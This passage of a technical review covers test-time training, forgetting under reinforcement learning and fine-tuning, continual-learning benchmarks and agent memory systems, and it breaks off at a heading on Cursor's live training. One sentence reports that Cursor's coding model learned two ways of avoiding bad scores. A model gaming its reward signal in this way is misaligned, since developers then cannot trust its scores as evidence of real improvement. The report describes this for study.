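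In 600-step runs with voting as the reward, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Training on a 40-problem contest also stayed stable and improved results on another contest. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, a modest difference that is consistent with their explanation. Stability also depended on the model. Under the same reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, so a short run without labels can help a developer choose which model to train.

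"Stable" here means only that the model keeps its general abilities. In the run on 32 misjudged problems, the model settled firmly on wrong answers to them even as it improved elsewhere. Test-time training with a vote may therefore preserve the model's general abilities without helping it solve the problem it is working on.

### Keeping lessons in the context

A model can also learn from failed attempts without changing its weights, if it writes down what went wrong. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TRT, in which the model plans a different strategy for each attempt, picks the best attempt itself, and compares the others with it. The model turns their faults into a short list of things to avoid, which goes into the context for the next round. For mathematics, the list also includes answers the model has already rejected.

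On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B both reached 100% after 64 rounds, ahead of a majority vote over 64 independent attempts. Zhuang and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the test is small. Their main test ran two OpenAI models on 203 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After eight rounds of two attempts each, o4-mini improved from 63.5% to 73.9% and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. A competing method that repeatedly merges solutions reached 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3.

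For o4-mini, the strategies and the list of lessons account for 3.0 points of the improvement. The other 7.4 came from running each program on tests that the model had written. These tests improved the choice among the rounds' solutions but barely increased the number of problems that at least one round solved. With a perfect way of choosing, accuracy would have been 78.3% without the tests and 78.8% with them. Running a program supplies information from outside the model, although Zhuang and colleagues describe TRT as working without external feedback. It shows what the code does, even if the model is wrong about the correct output.

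Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, offer a theory of how a model with fixed weights could learn from rewards in its context. They study a simple choice among several actions with unknown average rewards. In its simplest form, their learning rule gives action $a$ after $t$ tries the score

$$s_a = \frac{c}{t}\,\bigl(G_a - \lambda\,n_a\bigr),$$

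where $G_a$ is the total reward from that action, $n_a$ is how often the model has tried it, and $c$ and λ are constants. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose that after four tries, action A has earned 1 in three tries, B has earned 1 in its only try, and C is untested. With $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which give probabilities of 19%, 51% and 31%. Yu and colleagues proved that a one-layer attention network, trained on examples of this rule in action, can apply it to new rewards just by reading the history of actions and results.

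The proof shows that this kind of learning is possible inside a forward pass, but not that a large language model trained on ordinary text does it. The paper's practical method keeps past attempts and self-assessed rewards in the context, and it outperformed the base models in mathematics. Because it estimates those rewards by majority vote, it can also reward a popular wrong answer, but the mistake disappears with the context instead of entering the weights.

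No experiment has compared TRT with TTT-Discover on the same tasks, but there is some evidence on whether changing the weights helps. SDPO solved more of its hardest coding questions than a long conversation with feedback did. On the TriMul task, training improved substantially on what reusing stored solutions achieved. But on the single-cell task, OpenEvolve, which improves stored solutions with a frozen model, nearly matched TTT-Discover, scoring 0.70 to its 0.71 with the same number of attempts. Customers who can send prompts to a closed model but can't train it can only use methods that keep the weights fixed.

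### What remains when the problem is finished

AlphaProof's output is a proof that anyone can check in Lean. Its test-time training starts from a copy of the general network, so the original doesn't acquire what the specialist learned. TTT-Discover returns its highest-scoring solution, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the trained policy as only a means of finding it. The solution can be useful outside the training conditions. The team timed the TriMul programs only on H100 chips during training, but the best one also ran in less than half the time of the top human entry on the older A100. TRT starts each problem with an empty list of lessons, so it doesn't carry anything forward either, and lasting memory across tasks needs a further mechanism.

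TTRL is different because its product is the trained model. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also improved results on others, and earlier work found that training on a single MATH problem with a known answer improved results across the rest of the dataset. Weights adapted to one problem may therefore be useful for others. To use them, a developer would have to start the next problem from the adapted weights instead of the original ones, but each new round of training could then damage what the model had learned in earlier rounds.

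## Training on one task after another: how much is forgotten

When a developer trains the same weights on one task after another, training on later tasks can damage what the model learned from earlier ones. Reinforcement learning usually does less damage than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. Experiments from 2025 trace the difference to on-policy training, which tends to find solutions close to the model's existing behaviour. But tests from 2026 on less familiar tasks found that a model can still lose much of what it has just learned through reinforcement learning.

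### Why learning one task can damage another

A language model uses the same weights for every task. During training on a new task B, the gradient comes only from B's data, so nothing in the update resists changes that make the model worse at an older task A. For small changes to the weights, A's loss (the error that training on A had reduced) rises by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,\Delta_k^2,$$

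where $\Delta_k$ is the change in weight $k$. $F_k$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on A depend on it.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $F_1 = 10$ and $F_2 = 0.1$, and can learn B through any changes to them that add up to 1. Both weights help B equally, so training raises each by 0.5, which adds 1.26 to A's loss. Raising only the second weight by 1 would have taught the model B just as well and added only 0.05. A large model has far more ways to learn a new task, so how much it forgets depends partly on which one the training method finds.

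Researchers usually measure forgetting as the drop in a task's score after the model trains on later tasks. If a model scores 80 on task A after training on it, and 65 after then training on task B, it has forgotten 15 points. For longer sequences, researchers average the drops across tasks. Many include the last task, whose drop is zero because the model has not trained on anything since. With only A and B, including B makes the average 7.5 points instead of 15.

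Average scores can also hide forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The paper counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracts the changes expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, about 3% of the questions would go from right to wrong by chance, which leaves 9% as forgetting. Even then, the knowledge may still be in the weights. For example, some models specialised for coding added code to their answers to ordinary questions, which made the answers hard to extract.

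### Older remedies and lost plasticity

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples from old tasks into the new training data. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), notes that replay requires storage and can conflict with privacy rules. Another option is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind, uses the Fisher information to set the penalty for each weight. In the two-weight example, EWC would let training on B move the second weight while keeping the first almost fixed. However, these penalties leave the model less freedom to learn. A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small added module for each task. This nearly eliminates forgetting, but the modules accumulate, and learning one task helps less with others.

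A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton attributes this to ordinary training gradually using up the variety in the network's random initial weights, which gives it many possible features to develop. Forgetting scores don't detect this problem, because a network that learned nothing from a sequence of tasks would have nothing to forget and would score perfectly.

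### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and under GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. GRPO's reward depended only on success, and they left out the KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six general benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

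A model that learns less will often forget less, so comparing single runs could mislead. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on old benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly level as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but only by losing old abilities. The loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large drop in the old scores.

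They looked for the cause in a toy problem small enough to train many times. A three-layer network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfect. Forgetting was the drop in accuracy on clothing. Across both training methods, it followed a single curve when plotted against

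$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi),$$

the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on the new task. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. A similar curve explained 71% in the language models, where both quantities are harder to measure.

The starting model comes first in this formula, so the divergence is large when the trained model assigns very little probability to answers that the starting model favoured. With the two models swapped, the divergence explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem. The size of the changes to the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%.

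Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also tested an earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They found that many weights stayed unchanged only because the 16-bit number format rounded away very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, training changed weights throughout the network, and the models performed the same as those trained with 16-bit numbers.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing the training data in the toy problem, where it was possible to calculate which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the starting model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore has no special protection against forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning can do better if its training answers are close enough to the model's original outputs.

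### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and lowers the probability of bad ones, and either difference from supervised fine-tuning could matter here. To separate these effects, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One trained on the model's own correct attempts, with no penalty for wrong ones, and behaved like GRPO. The other used right and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore depended on the source of the attempts.

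For example, suppose the starting network sees a picture of a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 40%, "2" 15%, "8" 5%, and the odd labels 40% in total. Any even label earns the reward.

| Label | Starting network | Trained on its own correct attempts | Trained on a dataset that always uses "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 40% | 67% | 0% |
| "2" | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| "8" | 5% | 8% | 100% |
| Odd labels | 40% | 0% | 0% |

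Both trained networks always answer correctly. Training on the network's own correct attempts preserves the proportions among the even labels and gives a KL divergence from the starting network of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. The divergence after training on the dataset is ln(1/0.05) = 3.00. *RL's Razor* proves that keeping only the correct attempts gives the smallest possible divergence for a policy that is always right, and that policy-gradient training also ends at the closest such policy under certain conditions.

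These proofs use the divergence with the trained model first, which predicted forgetting slightly less well than the opposite order. The result for policy gradients also requires that any blend of two allowed policies is an allowed policy, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Nobody has explained why a change in behaviour on the new task predicts damage to unrelated abilities.

### Seven tasks in a row

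Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference over a longer sequence in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on seven question-answering datasets, one after another. The table shows accuracy in percent before training and after the whole sequence. The last two rows are general benchmarks not used in training.

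| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| ScienceQA (first task) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| PathVQA (sixth task) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |

Accuracy on a task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced general ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, to 33.2% when the model trained on all seven datasets at once. Training on one task after another therefore can't explain all of the harm.

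The comparison is less controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for reinforcement learning, which could reduce forgetting by itself. GRPO forgot less, but it also learned some tasks less well, as the PathVQA scores show, so the methods weren't compared at equal performance on new tasks.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty lowered the final average only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and had to restart several times. Training without a chain of thought gave 59.4%. Lai and colleagues therefore looked for a cause in the updates. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected interference of a reinforcement learning update with old tasks is roughly that of a supervised update multiplied by the variance of the reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.09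 when it succeeds 90% of the time, so the updates should interfere less with old tasks as the model masters the new one.

This can't be the full explanation for GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantages in every mixed group a variance of 1 and removes the effect. Yet it forgot about as little as RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and lost 2.1 points.

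### SDFT: learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use these examples for on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), works much like SDPO, but the teacher's privileged context is an expert's demonstration.

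This method works only if the demonstration makes the teacher more accurate without making it very different from the student. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and 100% as the teacher, with a demonstration in its context. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. *RL's Razor* implies that a student of this teacher should forget less than the fine-tuned model.

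A single model trained with SDFT on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn kept its earlier skills while it learned each new one. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each task dropped once training moved to the next. SDFT also did better than training on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher, so the teacher's quality doesn't fully explain the gain.

In another experiment, the model learned new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. Some test questions were directly about the articles. Others, such as which countries needed international aid that year, depended on them indirectly.

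| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Updating the model's weights with SDFT worked nearly as well as giving the model the article to read. But the article contained new facts about familiar kinds of event, so the result doesn't settle Byrnes's question about learning whole new systems of concepts.

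SDFT also helped a reasoning model learn from answers that came without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with SDFT but fell to 23.5% with supervised fine-tuning. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 4,180 with SDFT and to 3,273 with supervised fine-tuning. The lack of reasoning in the demonstrations may explain why SDFT avoided the damage that Kaur and colleagues found when the teacher had full solutions.

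SDFT takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Because it relies on the model's ability to learn from its context, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model but better on larger ones, by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and 7 points at 14 billion. Student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although their prompts included no such text. It was also hard to use SDFT to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons at length. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues didn't compare forgetting under SDFT with forgetting under GRPO. Self-distillation may not always cause little forgetting, since SDPO led to much larger losses in Adhinarta and colleagues' science experiments.

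### "RL Forgets!"

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies understated forgetting. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, so pretraining may already have covered similar material. Luo and colleagues assembled five recent tasks: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the model did poorly and gave the correct answers low probability before it was trained on them.

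The table shows Qwen3-VL-4B's average accuracy in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' method.

| Method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
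| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

These averages include the final task, so the average loss on the first four is a quarter larger, or nearly 18 points for GSPO. Models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 20 to 22.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and a smaller but still substantial 6.5 to 15 points with standard reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues blame a mismatch in the KL penalty. While a model trains on navigation, GRPO measures the divergence only on navigation prompts. The penalty therefore does nothing directly to stop the model's answers to medical questions from changing. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

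$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a limit of 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. At 0.01 the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. A large divergence doesn't have to cause forgetting either, because the model may only be wording its answers differently.

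The usual KL penalty did better than Luo and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it limits learning without reliably improving retention. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy during learning by less than a point and raised the final average by 3.7 points. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered them by 7.1 and 2.0 points. The penalty can evidently help even though it uses the wrong prompts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

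### Continual policy optimization

Measuring drift on old tasks directly would require their data, which a developer may have deleted. Luo and colleagues' continual policy optimization (CPO) discourages changes to selected weights instead. After each task, it measures how far every weight moved and adds those that moved furthest within each block of weights to a protected list. Training on the next task then includes a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected weights.

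CPO uses how far each weight moves to estimate which weights have high Fisher information, which avoids the extra computation that EWC needs. The rationale is that weights with a strong influence on a task's predictions tend to get large gradients, so they move further. The estimate is rough, since a weight might matter a great deal but hardly move because pretraining had already given it a good value.

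On the 4-billion-parameter model, protecting randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, about the same as GSPO's 55.9% with no protection. Protecting the weights that moved furthest raised it to 67.3% with a penalty on absolute changes, but only to 57.4% with a penalty on squared changes. A squared penalty becomes very weak for small changes, so it allows many weights to shift slightly at once, while an absolute penalty keeps shrinking changes until most are zero.

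CPO also preserved general ability. Average accuracy on 11 other image benchmarks was 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. The results were weaker for the smallest model, where CPO lost 11.5 points over the sequence and GRPO lost 11.6. CPO still finished ahead, mainly because it had learned more from each task.

### Do the findings conflict?

In all three comparisons, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The amount it caused varied, which may be partly because the studies tested different abilities. *RL's Razor* measured abilities from the model's original training after one new task. Luo and colleagues mainly measured skills the model had learned a few hours or days earlier in training, which may be easier to overwrite. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on general benchmarks also fell in their GRPO and GSPO runs.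 Unfamiliar tasks may be responsible, as Luo and colleagues believe, but their models and rewards also differed from those in the earlier studies.

The dispute about KL divergence is partly a misunderstanding. Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting the KL penalty, but the paper's reinforcement learning runs had no such penalty. *RL's Razor* claims that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Luo and colleagues object that this should hold only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. Plotting forgetting against divergence on both the old and new tasks, in the same training runs, would test the two views directly.

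Robot experiments suggest that on-policy training is sometimes not enough by itself. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on five manipulation tasks in a row, using GRPO and LoRA, which restricts each update to a small set of added weights. Before training, the model succeeded 57% of the time. They also changed one part of this setup at a time.

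| Set-up | Forgetting, in points | Success after all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with LoRA | 0.3 | 81.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| GRPO without LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% |
| GRPO on a 12-million-parameter model | 11.4 | 13.1% |

Without LoRA, the model ended up far worse than it had started, which looks more like a general collapse than a gradual loss of older skills. LoRA isn't always necessary, since Lai and colleagues updated all the weights and their model forgot little. Large updates may have caused the collapse. By one measure, training without LoRA changed the weights about ten times as much as a version of LoRA with a much larger set of added weights, where forgetting was only 0.6 points.

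Hu and colleagues also found that older remedies did not help when there was so little forgetting to prevent. Replay reached 80.2% on the same tasks, and EWC reached only 66.1% because it held back new learning. CPO's large gains therefore probably depend on a task sequence that causes substantial forgetting.

Forgetting appears milder in released models. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. When developers trained base models to reason, forgetting was mostly low (under 10% of questions), though higher for general knowledge and culture. The pattern was similar for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the two groups of models differed in much more than the training method. Commercial training also mixes many kinds of data, which may act as a form of replay.

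### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

If the training data determines how much a model forgets, a model might learn to write better data for itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that trains a model to do this. The model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A copy of the model fine-tunes on the self-edit, then answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage. The copy's accuracy is the reward, so reinforcement learning favours the self-edits that teach the model most.

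Fine-tuning on the passage itself gave 33.5% accuracy on such questions. Fine-tuning on self-edits from the trained model raised this to 47.0%, slightly higher than fine-tuning on text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when SEAL updated the same weights on self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

SEAL's forgetting is unsurprising because its reward measures only how well the updated model answers questions about the current passage, so a self-edit isn't penalized for overwriting older knowledge. Testing each update on earlier passages as well would add that penalty, but training would take more compute, and SEAL already has to fine-tune and test a model to score a single self-edit.

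### Sutton and Javed: a different learning rule

Sutton thinks the problem lies in how networks learn. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to develop one.

Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own step size, which the system learns from experience. If two weights have the same gradient but step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, an update moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few that need to change. EWC and CPO also restrict changes to some weights more than others, but they choose those weights by a fixed rule, while Sutton and Javed want the network to learn which weights should stay flexible.

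The other part addresses lost plasticity. An algorithm called continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights to a network as it learns, which restores the variety the network had at the start. Ordinary training then tests whether each new unit is useful.

Javed doesn't think developers could add these methods to an existing language model, because the step sizes have to develop together with the knowledge they protect. A new model would have to use them from the beginning. He and Sutton presented no results from a language model, and Sutton said they hope to achieve a much better form of continual learning in the next couple of years.

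In the experiments by Lai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, existing models learned several tasks in a row while forgetting little, which suggests that a fresh start is not always necessary. But those models practised one task at a time, and each update drew on many attempts. Javed is concerned with learning from a single stream of experience, where an update based on one example can damage everything the model knew before. He notes that Cursor avoids this by combining data from many users before it updates its code-completion model. Someone who wants to teach a personal copy of a model something specific doesn't have data from many users to combine.

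## Learning on the job after release

A released model can keep learning by saving notes for later sessions, or its developer can keep updating its weights from live use. Commercial products already save notes, but in tests from 2026, elaborate memory systems often did worse than keeping the whole history in the context. Cursor has slightly improved its coding model by training on users' reactions, though the model also learned two ways of avoiding bad scores. With either method, the model people use gradually diverges from the one its developer tested.

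### Continual Learning Bench

Most benchmarks treat each problem separately, so they can't show whether an agent learns from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) arranges 301 problems in six sequences, each with a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works but could not know from pretraining.

| Sequence | Problems | What an agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
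| Fixing issues in a codebase | 19 | how the code is organised |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating survival from clinical studies | 20 | patterns that hold across studies with different variables |
| Querying a database | 40 | what obscure table and column names mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | the weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
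| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | how demand grows for each product and store |

In the database sequence, for example, prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

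A strong model might score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its memory and with the memory wiped before every problem. They call the difference the gain. To compare sequences, they divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}.$$

On the database questions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged a reward of 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without it. The maximum is 1, so the normalized gain is 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44%.

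### Why keeping everything worked best

The simplest system in the comparison keeps all earlier problems in the context. Another gives the model a notepad where it keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after every problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compress the conversation as it grows.

The table shows leaderboard results from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, as of late November 2026, for models tested with more than one kind of memory. Reward is on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's score without memory and 100% is the maximum. Gain compares each system with its own score without memory.

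| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
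| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

With GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, full context earned the highest reward. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems often added false generalisations and outdated beliefs. Summaries can also omit details that matter later. In the radio sequence, the reward measures the overlap between the reported transmitters and the real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 with full context but only 0.22 with ACE, the same as with no memory. ACE's general lessons may not have preserved the exact frequencies the task required.

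Full context wasn't best in every comparison. Mem0 had a larger gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did better on both measures with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gains are also uncertain. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and their error ranges leave out chance variation in that single run. In the paper's table, which differs somewhat from the leaderboard, GPT-5.4's gain was 20.1 ± 9.1 points with full context and 20.2 ± 5.9 with Mem0.

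The sequences are short enough for much of the history to fit in the context. An agent that worked for a year would have to compress or discard some of its history, and a good memory system might matter more. The scores also don't show how well the best current models learn, because the leaderboard still lists only the 12 original systems, with models from spring 2026 or earlier. Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other tests include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

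Some agents relied too much on the latest feedback. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 king bed frames a year. After its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it switched to a forecast that rose from 321 frames to 580 over five years. Other agents ignored useful experience. In the clinical sequence, an agent had seen evidence about the relevant variables in earlier studies, but it submitted identical survival estimates for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current study didn't measure those variables.

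Agents also held on to early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In poker, Sonnet 4.6's total score fell from 317 without memory to 115 with the notepad. The notepad made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### When old lessons get in the way

A memory system can't help much if later tasks have nothing in common with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore built controlled sequences in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows, and compared them with ordinary sequences that didn't guarantee any overlap. The controlled sequences showed clear differences in how well memory designs learned, while the ordinary ones mostly didn't. On the ordinary sequences, memory often helped little or made performance worse, so a poorly chosen sequence could hide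 the benefits of a good memory system.

Lessons from one kind of task can also interfere with another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code and saved a skill only after it passed execution tests. Using each skill only on the family of tasks it came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with the same skills in memory. Across 27 further sequences, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing one memory across tasks was slightly worse than never updating it.

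Notes don't eliminate forgetting either. Hu (2026) found in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that some memory designs that help with new tasks cause severe forgetting of old ones. The model's weights haven't changed, but what the agent stores or retrieves no longer helps with the old task.

The evidence for memory is stronger when the baseline is an agent without memory. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory set-up beat that baseline across ten models. But adding a separate memory system to the agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) proposes using a read-only checker to test each lesson against the environment before saving it. This raised rewards and reduced costs on two benchmarks, and the advantage held across GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

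### New subjects and changing facts

Whether notes or weight updates work better depends partly on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes learning a new subject from keeping up as old answers become wrong. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off.

To learn new subjects, the model trained on tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. With SDFT, which updates the model's weights, the model finished at or above its original accuracy on all three tasks.

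To test learning of changing facts, the researchers collected Wikipedia statements that changed between November 2025 and February 2026, along with statements that stayed the same. GEPA was best at learning the changes, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With SDFT, that score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned less than GEPA but was the only weight-training method that learned changed facts without doing worse on the stable ones. No method did well, since even GEPA's best score on the changed facts was only 0.24.

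SDFT's result seems to conflict with its success in the experiment by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, where it learned about recent natural disasters. But those facts were new and didn't replace old ones. The July 2026 paper also changed SDFT to use the previous stage's model as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its old answers. That helps when the old answers are still right but could hurt when they aren't.

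In another test, the model used companies' annual reports to predict whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. The reports contain only weak clues, and GRPO's accuracy fell, probably because its reward often reinforced lucky guesses. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, though few future years were left to test by then. A developer would therefore need to know what kind of change to expect before choosing a method, and a deployed agent may face several kinds at once.

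### What companies have released

For years, ChatGPT has had a file of saved facts that the model can edit and the user can change or clear. In April 2025, OpenAI gave it better access to past conversations. In the comments on Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the writer gwern concludes that this feature retrieves text and summarises the user instead of training a separate model for each person. Users found that ChatGPT either knew a detail from another conversation or didn't, whereas training would probably produce vaguer recall across many conversations.

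Another commenter gives a commercial reason to avoid separate weights for each user. Any idle machine can serve a model that everyone shares, but a personal version has to run where its weights are loaded, and weights are much harder to move around than text.

Anthropic has since introduced a memory feature for Claude Managed Agents and a research preview called Dreams. *Grounding Agent Memory* cites both, along with Microsoft's documentation of memory in Copilot. Coding agents also use simpler text files. Claude Code, for example, can read instructions and past lessons from a file called CLAUDE.md, which several agents can share.

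### Cursor's live training

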